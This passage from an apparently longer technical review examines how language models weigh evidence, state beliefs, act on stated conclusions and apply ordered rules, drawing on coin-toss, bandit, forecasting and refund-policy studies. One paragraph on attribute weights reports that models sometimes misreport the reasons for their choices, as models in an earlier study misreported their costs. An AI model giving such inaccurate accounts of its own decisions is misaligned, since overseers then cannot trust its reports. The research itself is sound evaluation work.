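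The newer models faced the same opponent and the same selection of moments, so selection alone can't explain why the older model did so badly. The newer models were also highly confident less often. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the captured square a probability of at least 50% in about 5% of its captures, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The improvement could come from better tracking of the Regent, more selective confidence or both. The older model also belongs to a cheaper product line, so its age may not be the reason it did worse.

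The measured error also differed between two versions of the experiment. On the same day, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse than a uniform guess by 0.053 with the original set-up and by only 0.010 with a new one, a gap small enough to be chance. The new set-up let the model reason first and asked for the move and the beliefs in separate calls. Joshi changed six things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered, and Joshi doesn't claim they explain the original result.

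Joshi also looked at turns when the model could have won immediately by capturing the Regent. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash named the right square as a possibility on 98% to 100% of these turns, but gave it a probability of at least 50% on only 16% to 22%. When they did, they took the win in 181 of 203 cases. So their actions usually followed their beliefs when they were confident, and most of the missed wins came on turns when they were unsure. But some of those wins could still have been missed because of a faulty decision rule. A capture that doesn't find the Regent still removes a piece and may have very little downside, so it can be right to try one when the probability is only 30%.

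## Observation records and attribute lists: measuring evidence weights

A stated probability shows what a system expects now, but not how much evidence supports that expectation. The amount of evidence determines how far the next observation should move the probability. For example, a player who states the correct probability of a strong hand may still overreact to the opponent's next bet.

Suppose that one machine has worked in 6 of 10 trials and another in 60 of 100. An observer who at first considers every success rate equally likely, and then sees k successes in n trials, should predict another success with probability

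(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This model, the beta-binomial, gives 7/12 (58%) for the first machine and 61/102 (60%) for the second. If each machine then fails five times in a row, the predictions become 7/17 (41%) and 61/107 (57%). The first falls by 17 percentage points and the second by 3, although they started almost equal.

### A record and its summary

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of the amount of evidence. They told each model about a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. One version of the prompt listed 64 tosses in order, and another gave only the totals, such as 27 heads and 37 tails. The order of the tosses is irrelevant to the coin's chance of landing heads, so both versions should produce the same belief.

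The researchers then split each prompt into two branches. Both kept the text that had formed the belief and added sixteen new tosses, with 4 heads in one branch and 12 in the other. Because both branches start from the same state, the gap between their final predictions shows how strongly the new tosses affect the model. For an observer who follows the formula, the gap is 8/82, or about 10 percentage points.

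They measured each prediction in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to heads as the next item in the text. The estimate is its answer to a question, either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss. They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They could read the probabilities directly for the six smaller models, and they averaged repeated answers for the three largest.

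The two measures could disagree sharply. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose from 25% to 75%, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation rose by about 37 points, but its estimate of the number of heads in 100 tosses rose by only 1. When a source stated the rate instead, the same increase raised the estimate by about 50 points and the continuation by less than 1. An engineer who used only one measure would conclude that the model had ignored evidence that affected the other measure.

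To compare the list with the totals, Li and colleagues picked pairs of prompts that led to nearly the same estimate for the next toss (within two points). They also calculated how many new tosses each belief was worth, by fitting

final prediction = c + a × old share of heads + S × new share of heads.

With sixteen new tosses, the belief is worth 16 × a/S new tosses. For an observer who follows the formula, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so 64 old tosses are worth exactly 64 new ones. Li and colleagues call 16 × a/S the belief's weight, and statisticians would call it an effective sample size.

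| Model | Gap after list (points) | Gap after totals (points) | Effective sample size, list | Effective sample size, totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 13 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 26 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 15 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 10 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15 | 24 | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4 | 28 | 107 |

In five of the six models, the effect of the same new tosses depended on whether the prompt had presented the old ones as totals or as a list. The new tosses had more effect on Qwen3.8-27B after the list, and more effect on the other four after the totals.

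The gaps alone can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's gaps differ by a factor of 1.6, but its effective sample sizes are almost the same. Its estimate follows a list only about half as closely as totals, so a list had to be more lopsided than totals to produce the same estimate. New tosses also moved the estimate less after a list. Dividing a by S cancels this kind of compression, so the difference in Llama's gaps probably reflects how its belief translates into an estimate rather than how it weighs the tosses.

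When asked about the next toss, the three largest models treated lists and totals alike, but they gave 64 tosses the weight of only 21 to 32. An old toss therefore had between a third and a half of the influence of a new one. The result also depended on the question. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B gave the totals the weight of 100 tosses, while Qwen3.5-397B gave them the weight of 9.

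### Beliefs without a stored count

Li and colleagues propose that the models work out a new answer from the text each time instead of storing a count of the evidence. They found support for this when they let three models reason before answering. The models wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated the answer. With this reasoning, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer usually matched the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer implied by its own count in 179 of the 183 cases where the miscount made a difference.

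Newer commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before nearly every answer, valued both the list and the totals at 66 tosses. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, valued them at 58 to 64. GPT-6 Sol valued the list at 67 to 72 but the totals at only 39 to 49.

The distinction matters when repairing a model's belief. Li and colleagues steered some models' predictions by adding a vector to their internal activations. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, this shifted the continuation about as much as a real difference in the evidence did. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the artificial shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the shift from real evidence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the artificial shift lasted at least as well as the real one. Checking only the first answer would have made the repair look successful in all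 three models.

Summaries carry a similar risk when an AI agent on a long task replaces its log with one to save space. The summary can preserve the agent's current prediction but change how the agent responds to the next observation. The models erred in both directions, so no single correction would suit them all.

### Which attribute decided the choice

Tosses of one coin all deserve the same weight, but most decisions combine different kinds of evidence. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. They described each option by four attributes, each low, medium or high, and made each option better than the other on at least one. They then predicted the choices with a logistic regression:

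log odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × difference between A and B).

Low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1. Here is an example with invented weights and a constant of zero:

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | Low | High | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
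| Adherence | High | Medium | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.8, which means a 69% chance of choosing drug A. Efficacy contributes most to that choice.

Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning. They used regression to fit the weights on 400 problems per theme and tested them on 100 others. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for equal weights and 63.4% for counting which option was better on more attributes. The models' choices therefore followed fairly stable priorities.

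The models were less good at naming the main driver. When asked for the most important attribute along with their choice, they named the regression's main driver 61.0% of the time. In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni also had each model act as a judge, scoring how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the main driver 61.3% of the time. The models rarely named plainly irrelevant attributes, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging (0.3% of answers).

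The 61% figure understates how well the models described their own choices. Freedman and Toni defined the main driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the regression predicted. In about 20% of cases the model chose the other option, so if it reported an attribute that favoured its actual choice, that report could not match the main driver. If none of the reports in those cases matched, the models named the main driver in about 76% of the rest.

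Close calls also explain some of the mismatches. Freedman and Toni compared the reports with the attribute that most favoured the chosen option, and sorted the cases by how far that attribute led the runner-up. The reports disagreed in 42% of the closest quarter of cases and 11% of the clearest quarter. The clear cases are better evidence that models sometimes misreport their reasons, as the models in the diagnosis study misreported their costs.

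### Masking an attribute

A regression finds the weights that fit a model's choices on average, but the model may have used different weights in a particular case. Masking tests this by removing an attribute to see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni either deleted the attribute from both descriptions or set it to medium for both options. In the example above, setting efficacy to medium for both drugs changes the sum from 0.8 to −0.7, and the chance of choosing drug A falls from 69% to 33%. Doing the same to adherence lowers the chance only to 62%.

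They ran this test in three combinations of model and theme, which included 314 cases where the model and the regression disagreed about the main driver:

| Masked attribute | Choice changed after deletion | Choice changed after setting to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the regression | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Named by the model | 36.0% | 30.6% |

The regression therefore identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did. Because the test could have favored the model, it supports the fitted weights more strongly than their predictive accuracy does. Some choices would have changed even without masking, though. In the main experiment, two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time when the researchers reordered the attributes, swapped the labels or asked again.

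### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists have measured attribute weights in this way for decades. They use Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge can infer an outcome only from imperfect cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* uses as its example a study by Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would survive.

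Researchers fit two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the real outcome and the other predicting the judge's estimate. The lens model equation, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, present it, combines them:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome: how closely a weighted sum of the cues can match it.
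- Rs is the consistency of the judge: how closely a weighted sum of the cues can match the judge's estimates.
- G is the match of weights, meaning the correlation between the two regressions' predictions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It can be above zero if the judge uses a cue that the researchers left out, or combines cues in a useful way that a weighted sum cannot capture.

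Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. A judge with exactly these values would have an accuracy of

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.53.

(The average accuracy in the studies was 0.55, which differs from this judge's accuracy because a product of averages need not equal the average of the products.) If this judge became perfectly consistent, accuracy would rise to 0.64. Correcting the weights instead would raise it to 0.65, and doing both would raise it to 0.79. Going further would require more informative cues or a better way of combining them.

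A low Rs suggests an easy repair, which is to replace the judge with the regression fitted to its judgments, because the regression applies the same weights consistently. Across the studies, these regressions had an average accuracy of 0.64, higher than that of the judges they imitated. If G is low, the weights themselves need to change. The equation can't be used to detect poor calibration, because correlations don't depend on the scale of the estimates.

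*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* used the equation to locate a fault in nurses' judgements of whether patients were at risk. The nurses were less accurate with simulated patients than with the same kind of case on paper. G was lower with the simulated patients but consistency was about the same, so the nurses were using the vital signs differently rather than applying their knowledge more erratically. A nurse who regularly overlooked a reading on a monitor would also have a lower G, so this result alone cannot show whether the nurses misweighted a sign or failed to notice it.

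Freedman and Toni's regression covers only the judge's half of the lens, because their problems had no correct answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses an organisation's decisions for the other half, to test whether a language model gives cues the same weights as the organisation does.

A regression can also predict choices well without describing how a system makes them. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* criticises the usual lens model for focusing on the accuracy of judgements at the expense of the process behind them. Freedman and Toni tried two alternative formulas, including one with no fixed weights for the attributes. The original formula and both alternatives predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of choices, but the main driver differed between any two of them in 4% to 7% of cases.

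### Correlated attributes

Weights are hard to measure mainly because attributes often rise and fall together, as the prior and the evidence did in some of the poker hands. Suppose a lender's software receives each applicant's income and savings on a common scale, and the two are always equal. We can then work out only the sum of the two weights from its decisions, however many applicants there are.

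Attributes in real cases are rarely perfectly correlated, but even imperfect correlations make their weights hard to estimate. When two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, testers need about five times as many cases to estimate each weight as precisely as they could if the attributes were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.99, they need about fifty times as many.

Correlation between attributes can also hide a serious misweighting. Suppose repayment depends only on savings but the software uses only income. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.9, G is also 0.9, which seems excellent. G would fall to zero among applicants whose income and savings were unrelated, such as those in a new market.

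Testers can avoid this problem by inventing cases in which the attributes vary independently. Freedman and Toni nearly did this, but they left out pairs in which one option was at least as good on every attribute, which creates a slight correlation. If they drew the levels uniformly, the correlation between any two attribute differences is about −0.19, too weak to affect the weights much. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) changes one cue at a time and holds the others fixed. It also asks the model directly to identify the cue, which separates a misweighted cue from one the model failed to notice. It finds that models can identify a cue without giving it a matching influence on their judgement.

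Varying attributes independently produces cases that would hardly ever occur, such as an applicant with a very high income and no savings. A model may treat such a case as a mistake or a sign of fraud, and may weight the attributes differently than usual.

### What masking can distort

Masking also breaks the link between correlated attributes, but it changes the case the model is judging. If a description omits a drug's safety, a model may infer it from the other attributes or treat the omission as a warning. Setting safety to medium for both drugs avoids the omission but adds a claim that may be false. Freedman and Toni found that both methods changed choices at similar rates, which makes it less likely that either distortion explains their main result. The masking results did not always match the regression's ranking of lesser attributes. For Qwen3-14B's choices between policies, the regression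 ranked compliance slightly above safety, while both forms of masking ranked safety higher.

Replacing evidence with irrelevant text can also change the influence of the remaining evidence. Li and colleagues found that adding a short passage about a town library after a list of sixteen coin tosses reduced the list's effect on Qwen3.8-27B's continuation by 20%. A tester who replaced one attribute with such filler could mistake the filler's effect for the effect of removing the attribute.

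Masking one attribute at a time also fails when either of two attributes is enough to decide the case. If the lender's software rejects anyone with a low income or low savings, an applicant with both is still rejected when testers mask only one. Testers would have to change both together to see their influence. Similarly, correcting only one of the chest-pain chatbot's two faults left the patient at home.

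## Bandit problems and unanswerable questions: acting against a stated conclusion

A system can weigh its evidence correctly, reach the right conclusion and then act against it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap in language models. They have looked for it in gambling problems with a well-understood strategy and in questions that nobody can answer.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses among several slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player has a fixed number of pulls and wants the largest total reward. Pulling the arm with the best record earns money now, but another arm may have a higher average, and the player can find that out only by pulling it.

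The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the usual formula:

UCB value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The player always pulls the arm with the highest value. Here is an invented case after 20 pulls:

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
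|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| B | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

Arm A looks best, but the rule picks arm C, because two pulls reveal very little about it. The rule assigns an infinite value to any untried arm, so it starts by trying every arm once.

### What the Gemma 2 tests found

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024. They told the 27-billion-parameter version to write down the UCB rule, calculate the value of every arm and act on the results. The model played 64 bandits for 50 pulls each.

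They scored "knowing" by the model's calculation, which counted as correct if the arm it gave the highest value was the arm with the highest true UCB value. They scored "doing" by the arm the model chose. A choice was optimal if that arm had the highest UCB value of all, and greedy if it had the highest value only among the arms already tried.

The reasoning was correct in 87% of steps. In those steps the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal choice 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

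Under these definitions, a greedy error can happen only while some arm is untried, because once every arm has been tried, the best tried arm is also the best overall. Untried arms have infinite values, so "knowing" at such a step takes hardly any calculation. Most of the measured gap is therefore a failure to try new arms.

The models also explored too little when nobody mentioned UCB. With ten arms, the 9B and 27B models tried about 65% of them in 50 pulls and the 2B model tried 40%, with almost no new arms tried after the first ten pulls. When the arms were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of them, a difference that is hard to explain by a settled preference for safe rewards.

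The smallest model also showed what Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias, repeating whichever action appeared most often in the prompt. To test this, they generated random histories, repeated the last action up to 100 times and measured the probability of each possible next action. The 2B model favoured the repeated action 96% of the time, even though the history contained a better one, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

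The 2B and 9B models both lost less reward after reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and choices that earned more reward. The 2B model tried 12 percentage points more of the arms. Its share of frequent actions fell from 70% to 35% when there had been up to ten repetitions, but stayed high when there had been many. Adding a reward for untried arms during training raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%.

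According to the paper, this training also narrows the knowing-doing gap. But the paper reports the UCB test only for the 27B model without this training, so the improvement might not come from following stated values more closely. In another experiment, the 2B model learned to play about as well as the UCB rule by imitating its choices, without any written reasoning.

### Newer measurements

Much stronger models have replaced Gemma 2, so its percentages are out of date. We can't tell from later bandit tests how far the gap has closed. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a three-arm version of the UCB test on Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it to draft a plan first and then act. The original model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and chose the right arm in 41.6% of those. After training, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%.

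Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap shrank. But random guessing among the three arms would be right a third of the time, so neither version can be said to know the answer, and the test provides little evidence about whether they act on what they know. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested language models on two-armed bandit problems. Either both arms paid out 25% of the time, or one paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The models explored too little in both cases. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed how the choices looked but not the underlying strategy.

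*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that a model may also fail because it knows the right mix of actions but cannot choose at random in those proportions. This could matter in a game such as poker, where a good player sometimes has to bluff. It explains the UCB results poorly, because the UCB rule selects a single arm unless several are tied.

### Why the gap may not be what it seems

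In the paper's own example of the gap, Gemma 2 acts on its stated conclusion. It has pressed only the blue and green buttons. It calculates a value of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and writes that the other buttons have infinite values. Then it states that green has the highest value, and presses green. The mistake is concluding that green is highest after giving the other buttons infinite values. The test counts the reasoning as correct because it scores only the values.

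A value that a model calculates on request also may not be its belief. A UCB value isn't an estimate of the reward, since nobody expects arm C to give a reward of 2.03. A model might calculate the UCB values as an exercise and then choose the arm with the highest average reward. This choice would disobey the instruction to follow UCB but agree with the model's belief about which arm is best.

The greedy choice also does not always reduce reward. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than the UCB rule, which uses its first 20 pulls to try every arm. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pulls. With so few pulls, a choice counted as "optimal" because it follows the UCB rule may not be the one that earns the most.

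Copying earlier actions would produce the same gap. In the example, the model had pressed green seven times and blue four times, so copying the most frequent action would also have led to green. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) notes that language models contain a known copying mechanism that finds an earlier match for the current text and repeats what followed. The test with random histories suggests that copying isn't the main cause in the 27B model, but the model wasn't asked for UCB values in that test.

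Testers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Make a poor arm the most frequent in the history | The model picks the poor arm |
| Preference for a label | Shuffle the labels at every step | The choice follows the label |
| Wrong conclusion from correct values | Ask which arm has the highest value | The model names the wrong arm |
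| Written values not used | Replace them with different values | The choice stays the same |
| Failure to explore | Make the model try every arm once first | Later choices are nearly optimal |

Schmied and colleagues made the last of these changes, and the 27B model then did almost as well as the UCB rule. The model could use the results of its pulls once it had them, so a general inability to act on its knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as a failure to carry out an algorithm that the model can write correctly, and recommends running the algorithm in an external interpreter instead. Agents that misapply a written procedure raise a similar problem.

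Researchers can also look for values that the model never wrote down. In *Represented but Not Used*, Aghzal (2026) decoded the value of each action from an agent's activations, even when the agent picked a worse action. Aghzal also found value-related patterns in the activations that changed the agent's choices, which is stronger evidence than decoding alone.

Sobotka and colleagues count it as a gap if a model has an accurate estimate available when it decides but fails to use it. They argue that it doesn't matter whether the decoded belief is the one behind the action. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish information the model didn't use from a conclusion it reached and ignored.

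*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with a better-informed player mixes the effects of missing information with failures to use the information the agent had. It therefore compares agents with a player who has only the agent's information. The UCB test meets this condition, but the lost-reward figures do not, because they compare the model with a player who already knows the best arm.

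### Forecasts that nobody can make

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether the price of an asset would be higher ten trading days later. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal told the models in the prompt that the search couldn't return information about the future. He treated declining as the correct action and counted any probability a model gave as a commitment. The price was higher after ten trading days in half of the 40 cases.

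| What the model saw | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel raised commitment by 48 percentage points but hardly changed the stated probabilities, whose average distance from 50% was 4.7 points with the question only and 7.7 with the full panel. Aggarwal concludes that the fault is in the decision to answer, not in ability or belief.

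To rule out inability as an explanation, Aggarwal attached panels about cryptocurrencies, sports and the weather to questions whose answers were in the panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models made one mistake in 859 answers and never declined, so they could read the panels and were willing to answer when they should.

The models could also recognise an unpredictable question when told to look for one. Aggarwal instructed them to classify each price question as knowable or not before acting. With the full panel, they called the question unpredictable 90% of the time, and commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered commitment only to 47.6%.

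After calling a question unpredictable, the models committed to an answer in only 4 of 910 cases. This is almost the opposite of the UCB result, because the models nearly always acted on their stated conclusion. They may usually fail because they don't consider whether a question is answerable. But the instruction may also have hinted at the right answer, whereas the instruction to be thorough did not. In Aggarwal's pilot runs, an explicit "unknowable" option was enough to suppress the effect.

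Another of Aggarwal's experiments comes closer to showing a real knowing-doing gap. Six open models had to report their predictive edge, and 89% of the times they committed, they reported almost none.

### Whether belief is excluded

The evidence about belief is weaker than the evidence about ability because the prompt asked for a probability only when a model chose to answer. The comparison is therefore between about 30 answers to the bare question and about 260 answers given with the full panel, and nobody knows what the models believed when they declined. Asking for the probability in every case, in a separate conversation as in the diagnosis study, would fix this.

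Most of the commitments were also very cautious. The commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5% if we count only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%. The prompt invited the model to give a client its "best directional probabilistic call" and stated no penalty for a weak forecast. A model may answer 55% because it assigns little harm to a weak forecast, and the disagreement would then be about how harmful weak forecasts are.

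A belief that barely changes can also be wrong. With the full panel, the stated probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%. Given one price that rose and one that didn't, the models assigned the higher probability of a rise to the one that didn't 65% of the time. They tended to follow recent trends and agreed with one another in 90% of cases, so a few reversals in the period studied could explain the poor score.

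Aggarwal also tested whether the panel had to be true, using 24 new price events:

| Panel | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure taken from another date | 36.8% |

Aggarwal interprets this as a response to the panel's authoritative appearance rather than its information. However, the models could not detect the substitution, so a model that based its forecast on the figures would have reacted to real and false ones alike. A better test of appearance would keep the layout the same and vary how strongly the figures pointed up or down.

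The averages also don't show how much the models differed. The three Claude models went from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with the full one. Four models never committed, although one of them mostly gave unreadable output. Three others committed almost every time.

### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. After training, the model did not commit to an answer on any of the 40 price questions, whichever panel it saw, but it still answered the questions that the panel could settle.

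The model might just have learned to decline any question about the future. To check, Aggarwal wrote answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and unanswerable ones about the present, such as what a covered die showed. The model declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present and none of the 48 answerable ones about the future.

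A model can therefore learn when to decline without learning anything about markets. Aggarwal goes further, arguing that a system that can go from 54% to 0% "was never missing the concept". But the 54% comes from the 12 larger models and the 0% from the small one, so training the small model can't show what caused the larger models' errors.

The repair also depended on the answer format. When a prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. One version, trained on 516 of the cases, committed to an answer on all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrencies and the weather, and its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

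Aggarwal argues that the model declines correctly only when the format lets it reason. This doesn't fit the 40 price questions, where the format put the reasoning after the decision. That reasoning can't have produced the refusals, so the unfamiliar format may itself have been the problem.

The training also affected the probabilities. Its examples used only 90% for yes and 10% for no. In the restrictive format, the model's confidence on the answerable questions averaged 84%, but it got 57% of them right.

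## Agents following ordered rules: misreading or misapplying

An AI agent that follows a written procedure must work out the facts of a case and then apply the right rule to them. If it takes the wrong action, it may have misread a fact or misapplied the rules to facts it read correctly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) checks the two steps separately by generating cases in which both the facts and the right action are known.

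### Models that choose without writing

Most of the systems they tested were System One models, which make quick choices inside other software and are named after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. In September, Almeida (2026) announced the first, Jev, for his company TypeSafe AI in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev receives a description of a situation and some questions, and returns a choice from a list, a score or the probability that a statement is true. It never writes text, so there is no reasoning to inspect when it chooses badly.

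Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems. Fourteen were System One models, including Jev and a public beta of OpenAI's Decisions API. The other three were ordinary language models, which they scored by the probability each gave to every option. For comparison, they also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers. It took 2.3 seconds for a typical case, about eleven times as long as Jev, and cost about 73 times as much.

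### One case and four wrong actions

In each generated case, the model acts as a home robot following house rules or a support agent following a refund policy. It sees four numbered rules and a default action, and has to apply the first rule whose condition holds. It also sees a trace of what the agent has done and observed so far. The trace determines eight yes-or-no facts. The rules use four of them, and the other four are distractors, each suggesting an action outside the procedure. A later event may reverse an earlier fact.

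Here is an invented case on the same plan, shortened to one distractor. The refund policy is:

1. If the order is under fraud review, pass it to the fraud team.
2. If the item arrived damaged, send a replacement.
3. If the return window has closed, offer store credit.
4. If the customer paid with a gift card, refund the gift card.

Otherwise, refund the bank card.

The trace reads:

- The agent opened the order. It was under fraud review, and the customer had paid by bank card.
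- The agent opened the customer's message. The customer wanted to speak to a manager.
- The agent looked at the photo. The item had arrived damaged.
- The agent checked the dates. The return window had closed.
- The agent reloaded the order. The fraud review had ended.

The correct action is to send a replacement, because rule 1 no longer applies and rule 2 does. The model could go wrong in four ways:

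| Error | Action | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False rule | Pass to the fraud team | The review has ended |
| Skipped rule | Offer store credit | The window has closed, but rule 2 comes first |
| Irrelevant fact | Call a manager | The customer did ask for one, but no rule mentions it |
| Default | Refund the bank card | The default applies only when no rule does |

None of these actions alone shows whether the model misread the trace. A model that offers store credit may have missed the damage, or noticed it and ignored the order of the rules.

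### Asking about the facts separately

The researchers therefore also asked each model about the facts, such as whether the order was currently under fraud review. The model answered each question from the same description, without seeing the other questions or its other answers.

Correct answers can point to a fault in the decision only if the questions cover everything the decision depends on. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't involve the model at all. Take a group S of cases that have the same rules and the same correct answers to the questions, and write G(s) for the set of correct actions in case s. The questions are sufficient for that group if

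⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S,

which means that at least one action is correct in every case in the group. Suppose that testers forgot to ask about damage. The case above would then have the same answers as one in which the item arrived intact and the right action is store credit. No action is right in both, so a model could answer every question correctly and still not have shown that it knew enough to decide. In the generated cases, the questions covered all four facts that the rules use, and each of the 16 combinations of those facts has exactly one correct action.

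The researchers gave the models 1,200 cases in several forms. The table shows how often five of the models chose the right action when given the trace alone, the trace followed by their own answers about the rule facts, or a correct list of all eight facts without the trace.

| System | Trace | Trace and own answers | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79.1% | 96.8% | 100% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
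| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 82.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 100% |

Jev answered the fact questions almost perfectly and applied the rules perfectly to a list of facts, but it got a fifth of the cases wrong when it had to do both at once. Another fast model, Gemma-4-31B, didn't have this problem and chose correctly from the trace 99.1% of the time. Three others, including Cloudflare's Clef-27B, got only 71% to 87% right from the list of facts, so they had trouble with the rules themselves.

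### Equal accuracy, different errors

Jev made 251 errors on the trace alone. In 125 it skipped a rule and applied a later one whose condition also held, in 103 it acted on an irrelevant fact, and in 23 it fell back to the default. Jev never applied a rule whose condition was false. OpenAI Decisions did so in 149 of its 250 errors.

In at least 131 of those 149 errors, the model had answered all four questions about the rule facts correctly, which suggests that misreading did not cause most of them. GPT-6.1 also mostly applied false rules (62 of its 86 errors), but misreading does seem to explain its errors, because it had all four facts right in only 26 of the 86. It gave wrong answers about the facts in at most 9.5% of all cases. If those answers were unrelated to its wrong actions, they would be expected in about 8 of the 86 errors, but they appeared in 60.

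Jev might also make errors by overlooking the first condition that holds when choosing an action, then following the rest of the list correctly. It would then apply a later rule if one held, and otherwise the default. The first applicable rule was equally often rule 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each later rule held half the time. If Jev were equally likely to overlook any of the four, it would choose a later rule in about 53% of these errors and the default in 47%. The actual split was 84% to 16%. Jev seems to favor other rules whose conditions hold, although mainly overlooking rule 1 could produce a similar split.

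### Changing the trace

Li and colleagues tested several explanations of Jev's errors by rewriting the trace without changing the facts that decide the case. Stating the observations in neutral language raised Jev's accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, so the wording was not the problem.

Removing the irrelevant facts raised Jev's accuracy by 7.8 points, or about 94 cases. That is close to the 103 errors in which Jev had acted on such a fact, as we would expect if the irrelevant facts caused those errors and few others. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* also reports that extraneous information lowers Jev's accuracy. The same change raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%, so distraction was its main source of error.

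Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the trace raised Jev's accuracy by 7.9 points when the evidence followed the order of the rules and by 10.8 when it was in reverse order, but Jev still skipped rules in both cases. Adding a short list of the current values of the four rule facts after the trace nearly closed the gap, raising accuracy to 97.4%. A list of the four irrelevant facts in the same form lowered accuracy to 75.1%, so the benefit didn't come from extra text. The researchers conclude that Jev has difficulty gathering evidence scattered over a trace before it applies ordered rules.

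### Replacing one step

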